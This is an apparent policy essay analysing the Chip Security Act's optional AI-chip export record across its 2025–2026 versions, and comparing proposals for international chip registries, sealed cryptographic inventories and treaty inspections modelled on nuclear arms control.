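The Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the AI chips that companies export. It would not require anyone to count chips at the factory. Most of the public argument has been about the bill's mandatory location checks.

### The record clause

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version of the bill on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. Section 4(c) of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would allow the Secretary of Commerce to:

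1. verify who owns an exported chip and where it is
2. "maintain a record" of covered chips that includes the location and current end-user of each one
3. make companies with export licences for these chips supply the information for the record

The bill says the Secretary "may" do these things but "shall" require the location check. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to require a way of verifying the location of every covered chip before anyone exported it or transferred it abroad. Commerce could comply by enforcing these checks without ever creating a record.

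The location checks would still need a list of chips, but the bill would allow the chip designer or the exporter to keep it. In that case, Commerce would learn of the failures a company reported but could not tell whether the company had checked every chip it sold.

If Commerce did keep a record, the clause would require it to contain very little. In the earlier example of 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, the record would have to give the building and either the cloud firm or the AI developer, depending on how Commerce defined "end-user". It could leave out the investment fund and the company the fund set up to own the chips, because Commerce may verify ownership but does not have to record it. The clause doesn't mention serial numbers or keys. Since a covered "product" can be a computer as well as a chip, Commerce could give a whole server one entry. The server's owner could then sell one of the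 eight chips inside without making the record false.

The phrase "current end-user" creates another weakness, because Commerce could overwrite the old name at each sale and lose the history that helps investigators work out who last had a missing chip. The clause does not stop the department from adding an identifier, an owner and a history by regulation, so it could fix these weaknesses without going back to Congress.

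The people drafting the bill were also unsure what kind of record they wanted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from late August, contains the bracketed note "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The draft suggests that the record might cover each export or transfer, or each licence or application. Either would list past events, and an official would have to work out from them where a chip is now. The amendment that Huizenga offered in June 2026 drops the question and keeps the original wording, which is much closer to a registry because it describes a record of chips with the present location and user of each.

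Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with checking compliance with a treaty later. If Commerce had to list every exported chip by a fixed date, it might do so badly, whereas with discretion it could begin with large orders to risky countries. But a small agency does its compulsory work first, and the bill requires many studies and reports from Commerce, so an optional record might be delayed. Requiring Commerce to record large orders and allowing it to add smaller ones later seems better than either approach.

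Commerce may not need the clause to start making sellers report transfers, since CNAS believed in 2025 that BIS could do so under its existing powers. The clause would put that authority beyond dispute, and later versions would extend the authority to companies that hold no licence.

### How the bill changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft dated 15 July, extended the time allowed for introducing location checks from six months to a year. More importantly, it changed the requirement that chips be "outfitted with" a security mechanism to one that they be "secured by" one, and it listed inspections and company certifications among the acceptable mechanisms, so a company could comply without changing the chip. Supporters' summaries have not always made this clear. In March, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) still described the bill as requiring chip manufacturers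 to adopt "technical security measures".

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote that day. In late June, Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, submitted another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The House never adopts many of the amendments its members submit, so the June text shows only what Huizenga wanted by then.

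| Version | Deadline for the checks | Who must supply information for the record | Accepted checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | Any mechanism that verifies location | Optional |
| House draft, July 2025 | One year | The same | Inspections, company certifications, pings or another reliable method | Optional |
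| House draft, August 2025 | One year | The same | The same | Optional, with the drafters' question about what it is |
| Committee text, March 2026 | One year | Also companies without a licence that help to produce, sell or transfer the chips | Similar, with Commerce choosing | Optional |
| Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 | One year | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting an exported chip | Similar, and Commerce may vary them by region and company | Optional |

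The bill has improved as a registry law mainly by widening the duty to supply information. A broker in Kuala Lumpur who buys a used server from a neighbour may not have an American licence, and under the 2025 versions Commerce could not have used this clause to request information from the broker. The June list would cover the broker if the sale counts as a licensed transfer or the broker is involved in distributing the chips. American officials would still have trouble punishing a broker who ignored the request.

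The compulsory check has become less useful to a registry. The 2025 versions required "location verification", but the 2026 versions require only a reliable way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", which the June text defines as a country under an American arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names. If Commerce's record places a chip in Johor and its owner sells it to a company in Bangkok without telling anyone, a check that the chip is not in China would still succeed, and the record would still wrongly place the chip in Johor.

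The duty to report problems has also weakened. In the 2025 versions, licence holders had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce to write a rule under which companies would report every failure to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. In June, "includes a reporting requirement" became "may include a reporting requirement". Under that version, Commerce could lawfully have no record and receive no reports of failed checks.

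The June text also makes the checks depend on a study. Commerce would have to recommend suitable mechanisms within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year, and the rules need only go as far as its own recommendations. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, those deadlines would fall on 18 July, 16 September and 20 December 2027. Rehman calculated from similar deadlines in the March text that improved mechanisms could come as late as December 2030. The record has no deadline, so Commerce could open one as soon as the bill became law, or much later.

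Waiting a year instead of 180 days matters because the number of chips is growing so fast. If the stock of computing power abroad grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the world total seems to be growing, the amount added before the checks began would be

in a year: 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 times the starting stock

in 180 days: 2.5^(180/365) − 1 ≈ 0.57 times the starting stock

The longer deadline would therefore let about 2.6 times as much new computing power leave without a check. Some of it would come under the rules later, when somebody moved the chips to another country or a new user.

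### Chips that the record would omit

Under Huizenga's June amendment, the law would not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States, to demand security mechanisms for chips that are not for AI data centres, or to order a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. The security rules would also not apply to a company that only fabricates chips, such as TSMC.

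| Chip | Would the record include it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An H200 shipped to Malaysia in 2028 | Yes, if Commerce keeps a record | It is an exported data-centre chip |
| An H100 shipped to Malaysia in 2024 and still with the same user | Perhaps | Commerce could list it, but its new power to demand information is for chips "being exported" or transferred |
| An H100 in Tennessee | No | It has not left the United States |
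| An RTX 4090 in a Thai cluster | No | Nvidia designed and marketed it for gaming |
| An H100 bought in Texas and smuggled to China | No | The smuggler never applies for a licence or files a report |
| A finished chip stolen in Taiwan before its first shipment | Probably not | Companies would start reporting at export |
| A Huawei Ascend in Inner Mongolia | No | Neither Huawei nor its customers would report to Commerce |

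The largest exclusion by far is of chips located in the United States. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI estimates has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would have no entries. This is reasonable for export control, since the purpose is to find chips that have gone to China and the American government has other ways to investigate a data centre in Tennessee. But a record without these chips couldn't show how much computing power any large American company has. If a company put 6,000 new H200s in Texas and 4,000 in Malaysia, the record would show only the 4,000 in Malaysia.

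Smugglers can also avoid creating an entry by buying servers through an American front company, as if for use in Texas, and then taking them across the border. If a Chinese workshop later sent one of these chips to Singapore for repair, an official who looked it up would find no entry, and could not tell whether the chip had left the United States illegally or had been abroad since before the record began.

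Chips can also leave the record by returning to the United States. Suppose a Malaysian operator reports that it has sent 500 chips to a buyer in California. Commerce would close the entries, and nobody would check the chips again, because the law has no requirements for chips in the United States. A false report of return would end the checks, much as a false report of destruction would. Commerce could guard against this by keeping each entry open until American customs confirmed the import and the buyer confirmed receipt.

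The Senate bill covered everything in the export classes for AI chips and the computers that contain them, including gaming cards such as the RTX 4090. The June amendment excludes gaming cards but keeps the RTX 4090's data-centre counterpart, the L40. It also requires Commerce to keep adjusting the list so that only products designed or marketed for data centres remain on it. It excludes central processors and network switches too, which matters little because they do not perform the main computation in training a model.

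The ban on forced hardware changes would not stop Commerce from listing an A100, which can't sign replies, and having an inspector look at it. But checks on older chips would depend on visits and company statements.

The exemption for fabricators applies only to the rules on security mechanisms. The clause on information for the record covers anyone involved in the "manufacture" of an exported chip, so Commerce could apparently ask TSMC how many dies it delivered for each exported model. Those figures would help officials estimate how many chips were missing from the record. The figures probably wouldn't have exposed Huawei's front companies, because TSMC seems not to have known whom it was supplying.

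The June amendment would also let the Secretary waive any requirement after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that other export powers have failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The 2025 House drafts required fewer findings and only seven days' notice. A waiver would stop the compulsory checks, but the Secretary would not need one to avoid keeping the record, because keeping it is optional.

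### What ten officials could do

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the March version to give BIS enough extra work for ten full-time employees. In the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), each of them costs an average of $240,000 a year:

10 × $240,000 = $2.4 million a year

The total is $12 million between 2026 and 2031. It is a small addition for an agency that requested $450 million for 2027 alone, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

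The $12 million estimate covers finishing the regulations, processing licence applications, finding exporters without licences and writing the reports to Congress. It excludes the cost of a registry, which is reasonable because the clause on keeping a record is optional.

Storing the entries would be cheap, since ten facts about each of a million chips would fit on an ordinary laptop. The registry would need much better protection than a laptop has, though, because foreign spies would want to read it. CNAS thought BIS could collect sellers' monthly spreadsheets without new funding. Ten extra staff could certainly run such a registry.

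Following up the entries takes far more work. The earlier example of unreported resales produced 1,000 false leads a year. At two working days each, with 220 working days in a year, they would occupy about nine people:

1,000 × 2 ÷ 220 ≈ 9

That leaves one person for all the work the Congressional Budget Office had in mind. Alternatively, all ten could inspect data centres in pairs. If each pair visited one site a week for 44 weeks, they would make 220 visits a year, but nobody would be left in Washington to write the rules or compare the reports.

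Location signals would also cost money. Avellar's upper estimate for a network of landmark servers was $12.5 million a year, which is more than the whole six-year estimate. Chip companies could pay for the network, and Nvidia already runs part of such a system. That would save the government money, but the government would then rely on Nvidia to check its own customers.

Congress could also pay for inspectors through another bill. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a measure to station more BIS export control officers abroad (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A registry would be of limited use without these officers, and it would help them know which chips to look for.

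The Congressional Budget Office expected companies to spend less than $214 million a year supplying information, the level at which American law treats a new duty on business as major. It reasoned that companies would have the information readily available, which is probably true of Nvidia and large server makers but less likely for a second-hand dealer who has never recorded which chips are in which server. Even a cost of $214 million, spread over a million exported chips, would be $214 per chip, about half a percent of the price of a $40,000 chip.

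### Competitiveness and sovereignty

Supporters argue that the United States can sell more chips abroad if it knows where they go. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, as saying that a country exporting advanced chips must be confident they will not reach the Chinese military. The opening section of the Senate bill anticipates "streamlined and larger shipments" to more partners once the mechanisms are in place. This reasoning has some merit, because if an official can see that 5,000 chips shipped to Johor last year are still there, they have less reason to refuse a licence for another 5,000.

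But no version promises exporters this reward. The August 2025 draft came closest, with faster licensing for chips whose makers adopted improved mechanisms. Under the June 2026 amendment, Commerce would only recommend possible relaxations of the export rules and develop unspecified incentives. The Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to deny more licences under the bill.

Opponents fear that customers will go elsewhere. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to leave the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the bill's provisions on chip exports to China. Some of those provisions would stop Nvidia from selling certain chips at all, which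 would cost it far more than a record would.

A record is more likely to drive customers away if they can buy good chips elsewhere. If Huawei's total computing power is only about 2% of Nvidia's, as WireScreen's source estimated, a Malaysian cloud company that needs 10,000 leading chips next year has little choice, and having to file another form will not change its decision. The objection will become stronger if Chinese companies begin to export large numbers of good chips, so the yearly study of foreign competitors in Huizenga's amendment is a sensible precaution.

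Security concerns have influenced the text more. The Senate bill told Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally obtained chips, which could well include switching them off. The July 2025 draft replaced this with a clause saying that nothing in the law directs Commerce to require a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund goes too far when it says the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms, since not requiring something is different from banning it. But opponents who call the current bill a kill-switch law are objecting to a proposal that its sponsors dropped. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes the more serious objection, that the location software could give attackers a way in. A record based on sellers' reports and inspections would avoid that risk.

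Sovereignty is a harder problem, because an American agency would hold a record of machines that foreign companies own and keep in their own countries. Some of those countries restrict what data companies may send abroad. The June text directs Commerce to explain how the rules would work there and to be flexible, but it cannot change foreign law. If a country forbade its data centres to name their customers to a foreign government, Commerce could accept a gap in the record or refuse to license the chips. It would probably accept gaps for close allies and refuse licenses for other countries, so the record would be least complete in the countries the United States trusts most.

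China objects to the whole approach. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's reaction in July to a plan to add three export-control measures, aimed mainly at China, to the defence bill. China's opposition would matter a great deal to any attempt to turn the American record into a shared one, but it matters little to a record of chips in Malaysia, which needs Malaysian cooperation.

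### The bill in December 2026

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). By November, senators were considering three chip bills for their version, including the Chip Security Act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

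The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) says lawmakers and advocates thought Congress was more likely to act on the bill after news reports alleged that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. The allegation has no bearing on whether a chip record would work, but it made Nvidia's objections less persuasive in Congress.

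Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December. His committee has had Cotton's bill since May 2025. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites Politico as saying this was the first sign of his support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and expected to release the combined text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it.

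The chances of passage look good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The wording is less certain. Negotiators could use the Senate's 2025 text, the March committee text, the June amendment or a new compromise. Commerce would have 180 days to introduce the checks under the Senate's text and a year under the June amendment. Powerful gaming cards would be covered under the Senate's text but not under the June amendment. All the versions from May 2025 to June 2026 make the record optional, so the most likely result is a law that allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a registry of exported chips.

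### The withdrawn rule of January 2025

The Biden administration had tried a different way of keeping count. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how much AI computing power companies could send to most countries. The usual limit for a country was a combined total processing performance of 790 million through 2027. At about 15,800 for each H100, that is about 50,000 chips:

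790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

To enforce such a limit, BIS would have needed a running total for each country, but not the identity or current location of each chip. If a broker in a country with 50,000 H100s smuggled 1,000 of them to China, BIS's total would have stayed at 50,000. Because the rule limited imports, it would have done little to help an investigator trace chips that had left the country.

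Large cloud companies could avoid the country limits by obtaining an authorisation. This part of the rule expanded the existing programme under which approved data centres keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. It could have brought many more sites into regular reporting, and their inventory logs would have been a good start for a registry.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, just before companies had to comply with most of it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted this in its criticism of the Chip Security Act. The two measures would have worked well together, because a limit of 50,000 chips is easier to enforce if officials can see which chips count toward it, and a country that could show it still had all of its chips would have had a strong case for a higher limit.

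## An international registry, who would keep it and who could read it

The record Congress is considering would leave out every chip in the United States and every chip Huawei makes for Chinese customers. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would most want to know about the omitted chips in the other's country, and neither would let the other's commerce department keep the record.

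### Three forms

A world register is a single list kept by an international body. In a system of linked national registers, each country keeps its own list and shares agreed parts of it. A suppliers' register is kept by the few countries that make AI chips and their main components, and these countries require buyers to report as a condition of sale.

A world register makes it easiest to match records. If 500 chips leave Malaysia and only 480 arrive in Thailand, the registrar can see both entries without asking anyone's permission. But members would have to trust the registrar's staff and computers with their complete inventories, and one successful break-in could expose every member's inventory.

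Linked national registers require less of members, because companies report to their own governments and most secrets stay within the country. But each government has to believe what the others report about their own companies, and rivals doubt those reports most.

A suppliers' register requires agreement among only a few governments, which Belfield lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers need the chips, so the register doesn't depend on their trusting these countries. But buyers learn nothing about the chips the suppliers keep for themselves. Such a register could therefore help the United States watch Malaysia, but it could not reassure China about the United States.

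### The main proposals

| Proposal | Who keeps the record | What it holds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Not specified | Transfers reported by producers, sellers and resellers | Auditors decide who is liable for a diverted chip |
| Belfield | The producing countries | The identity, owner and transfers of each leading chip | The last holder is responsible for a diverted chip, and countries without approved AI rules cannot import more |
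| Al Ramiah and colleagues | An international technical body | Chip output and sales, with a separate record of each finished chip | National governments refuse licences, fine companies or cut off supplies |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | A technical body under a council of the United States and China | The location, type, number and identifiers of chips in larger clusters | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military action |

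Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement copies a rule in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. A new International AI Agency would check whether each country regulated advanced AI properly, and only countries that passed could import large numbers of leading chips. Belfield expects the threat of losing imports to work because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so no country can stock up and then ignore the rules. He acknowledges that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the agreement.

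Al Ramiah and colleagues propose two records. In the Global Compute Supply Registry, chipmakers and factories would report how many chips they had made, what the chips could do and who had bought them. A separate chain-of-custody record would follow each chip by serial number, with its owners, location and declared use. Keeping both helps because a chip that appears in the sales figures but not in the custody record is an obvious one to investigate. The international body could only warn of a problem, and national governments would have to act on the warning.

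### The treaty draft in detail

The treaty draft is the most specific of the four. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared, monitored site and file a register of those clusters. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice of any transfer, and get the technical body's approval for the transfer. Companies could keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

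The threshold of 16 follows from the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations for a single training run. At half their full speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

A single unregistered cluster is therefore too slow to be very useful, but a hundred of them could reach the limit in about a week if they worked together efficiently. The draft forbids this, but the register would not list any of the 1,600 chips involved. Spreading a training run across clusters is also getting easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which developers needed only about a hundredth of the usual connection capacity between groups of chips.

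The draft covers new chips better, because monitoring starts at the factory and continues until someone installs them in a declared cluster. Under the draft, countries need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of older chips outside such clusters.

The 120-day deadline also seems unrealistic. According to the draft's own appendix, countries would register clusters of 100 H100-equivalents by about day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. Honest countries would miss the deadline too, which would make deliberate stalling harder to recognise. A series of deadlines, starting with the largest clusters, would work better, and the draft discusses this option.

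### Whether a registry could be ready within a year

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry in which data-centre operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where the chips are, and report any sale. It rates the feasibility of this registry as high and estimates that it would take less than a year to develop. Both judgements are plausible, since the software is simple and a few companies own most of the chips.

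However, the paper makes the large political assumption that the major powers are as determined to act as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also leaves out enforcement. Millions of chips are already in use without any central record, and according to the paper, finding them and getting inspectors into data centres would be difficult. A registry might open within a year, but a rival would probably not yet have good reason to believe its records.

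Chips secure enough for a rival state to monitor remotely could reduce the need for inspectors, but they are not ready. In late 2025 the treaty draft reported no significant progress towards such chips and estimated that they would take another two to five years to develop. Each side would also need to be sure that the other had not built a secret weakness into the design.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments need not wait for this technology before making an agreement. Monitored sites could rely on inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. More advanced chips would mainly make monitoring cheaper and allow permitted work to continue. The argument is convincing for chips already in a monitored site, but the plan requires governments to let foreigners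 decide when their data centres must shut down.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including two others that differ in how they would check the record. They say *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) relies more on factory inspections, financial intelligence and investigations of illegal trade, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) relies more on devices in or beside the chips and on rerunning declared work to see whether the results match. A government could begin most of the first set of checks now. Many of the second set need further development but would show more about how a chip is used.

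### Why companies and armed forces would object

A chip inventory would interest competitors and foreign spies. If an AI developer's holdings at one site rise from 20,000 chips to 100,000, a much larger training run is probably coming. Sastry and colleagues warn that if a regulator holds records of how companies use their computing power, an employee who moves to a competitor could do damage. A chip inventory reveals less than records of training runs, but an employee could take that information to a competitor too.

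Armed forces have more to lose from disclosure, because an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets. The number of chips at an intelligence agency's site shows roughly how much data the agency can process, and sometimes the site's existence is a secret.

The treaty draft requires its technical body to protect confidential information but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. This makes sense for those two countries, since neither would rely on someone else's summary, but it is a bad deal for the others. France, for example, would have to disclose its clusters to both powers, but could see sensitive information about theirs only if their council chose to share it. Countries with large AI industries would probably demand a seat on the council or refuse to join.

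Secrecy has dangers too. Sastry and colleagues cite the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles put pressure on the United States to build more of its own. An accurate count of chips could prevent a similar mistake, although a government that learned it was behind might speed up.

Members could limit the risk by giving different readers different levels of detail. They might publish each country's total, show site totals only to other members, and keep the entries for individual chips secret until an inspection. Nuclear experts have worked on a similar problem. Sastry and colleagues describe "information barriers", which let an inspector confirm that a warhead has the properties its owner claims without learning anything else about it.

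### How a sealed inventory works

Standard cryptography offers a way to file an inventory without revealing it. Suppose a country has a million covered chips:

1. The country writes one line for each chip, giving its identifier, holder and site, and adds a long random number. It sorts the lines by identifier.
2. A computer applies a hash function to each line. This is a calculation that turns any text into a short code, or digital fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the text, or to find another text with the same code.
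3. The computer combines the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until a single code is left. A million lines take 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.
4. The country gives the other members this final code and the number of lines. The code may be only 64 characters long, and reveals nothing about the chips.
5. The inspectors and the country then draw line numbers at random, using a method that neither side can control.
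6. The country reveals the chosen lines, along with the 20 other codes needed to recalculate the final code from each one. If it has changed even one character since filing, the result will not match.
7. The inspectors go to the sites named in those lines and check the chips.

The random number in each line prevents guessing. Without it, a rival that knew a chip's identifier and holder could hash a line for every likely site until the result matched a code the country had revealed in step 6.

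The sample can be as small as in an ordinary inspection. If 1% of the lines are false, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false line. The other 999,701 lines stay secret, but the sample still reveals something about them. If 90 of the 299 chips are at one site, that site probably has about 30% of the country's chips, give or take five percentage points. A secret military site with 1% of the chips has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample.

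For such sites, the line could contain a code name instead of an address. The armed forces would take the chosen chips, usually only a few, to another building where inspectors could switch them on. This would show that the country still had the chips without revealing where it kept them, which may be enough for a treaty that limits a country's total computing power.

Inspectors who find a chip in a data centre can also ask the country to reveal the chip's line. If there isn't one, the country has to reveal the two lines between which the chip's identifier should have been. It can't add the missing line afterwards, because that would change the final code.

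A sealed inventory stops a country from changing its entries later, but the country could have left chips off the list before sealing it. To compare the list with factory output, the registrar would still need the country's total for each model, so members could not keep those totals secret from the registrar.

### A government that helps its own companies cheat

Smugglers evading American export law have to deceive the government, but those evading a treaty may have a government's help. That government can issue genuine papers for a fake company, warn a data centre before a visit, or delay an inspector's visa. Linked national registers are the most vulnerable because each government writes its own entries.

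Letting others read more of the list's entries won't reveal 50,000 chips that a government with a million has left off it. If those chips were imported, the best evidence would be the foreign seller's records, which the government can't alter. The treaty draft would use several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies, and argues that even secret government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels. A suppliers' register would already contain these records, though a front company in a third country could still hide the real buyer.

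The draft also depends on informants. It would protect them from retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from reporting violations, and offer asylum to them and their families. It doesn't offer rewards, because governments might object to other countries paying their citizens to inform on them. Rewards matter less here than in export enforcement, since someone who exposes a secret government programme probably cares more about safety than money.

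Members can request a challenge inspection of a building they suspect. The country has to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the meantime, officials from another member may search vehicles leaving the site, since a single lorry can carry a hundred chips. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. If 200 buildings looked equally suspicious and one contained the missing chips, inspectors would have a 10% chance of finding them in a year.

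The larger problem is that the council must approve each inspection unanimously. At first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for these inspections, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. A veto would arouse suspicion, and the other country could respond with spying or sanctions, but the site would remain uninspected. Denying the inspected country a vote would be better, although the United States and China might then refuse to sign.

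### A member with its own chip factories

A country that makes its own chips can keep them out of foreign sales records and understate how many it has made. A registry would therefore need inspectors at that country's factories. The treaty draft provides for monitoring the production of processors and memory, as well as testing, packaging and assembly.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles has been cited as a precedent. For thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of designated factories that had made the banned missiles, and weigh or sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry one. A finished AI chip fits in a coat pocket, so watching the gates would not be enough. Sastry and colleagues mention putting sensors on the manufacturing equipment and looking for undeclared purchases of materials. Both would be more intrusive than watching the gates, and chipmakers would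 worry about a rival's inspectors learning their methods.

Taiwan raises a separate difficulty because its factories make most of the world's AI chips, but China does not accept that it is a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty draft suggests a similar arrangement for chip factories.

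China would gain a good deal by admitting inspectors, because the draft presumes approval for chip sales between members, which would largely end the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Sales of chipmaking equipment would still need the council's unanimous approval, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Any chips it had bought would go out of date, but its factories could keep making new ones.

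### A country that never joins

Members could refuse to sell chips to a country outside the agreement, and under the treaty draft they normally would. Such a country could still rent members' chips remotely unless the members banned that too, but those chips would be at monitored sites. If a registered chip turned up in the country, its registry entry would show who had it last.

Refusing new sales does not affect the chips the country already has. Suppose it owns 30,000 H100s when the agreement begins and 3% fail each year. After five years, about 26,000 would still work. Even at 40% of full speed, the original 30,000 could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations for a single training run in less than a day.

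Belfield is probably right that the country would fall behind those with newer chips. But if the danger comes from a fixed level of AI ability, the country could still reach that level. The treaty draft would allow members to sabotage or attack the country's data centres after trying sanctions and other peaceful means. A registry would help little in deciding whether to do so, because the evidence would have to come from satellites and spies.

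China is the most important country that might stay out. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Without China, his proposed agreement would resemble the current export controls, with better records and a way for China to regain access to chips by accepting inspections. The allies would not learn from it how many chips China was making.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

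Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear treaties, and some of what they borrow suits AI chips well. Like enriched uranium, the chips are hard to make, and their supply is even more concentrated. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies.

The basic equipment used for nuclear inspections would also work for AI chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to the treaty draft, and a seal works as well on a server rack as on a container of uranium. The agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, which is similar to the estimated number of data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. Inspecting every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would be a much larger job.

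Chips are easier to track than uranium in one respect, because inspectors can count them and identify each one, whereas they have to weigh or measure nuclear material, which always leaves some error. But uranium gives off radiation that instruments can detect, while a hidden chip looks like any other electronics. Uranium's enrichment level also indicates what it is suitable for, whereas the same H100 can help to design a medicine or a weapon. A register of chips therefore needs separate checks on what the chips are being used for.

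The greatest difference is who accepts inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to open their weapons programmes to the agency. Under an agreement on AI, the two leading powers would themselves have to accept inspection. A better model is START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals. They exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. But the treaty allowed each side only 1,600 missiles and bombers, all of them large and owned by governments. Private companies own most AI chips, so each country would also need laws requiring those companies to cooperate. The United States passed such a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

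The nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. The treaty draft therefore suggests smaller first steps, including a yearly confidential exchange in which the United States and China would tell each other the locations and capacities of the data centres that run their most important AI systems. This seems a sensible start, because the largest sites are already visible by satellite, so each government would reveal little and could check much of what the other told it.
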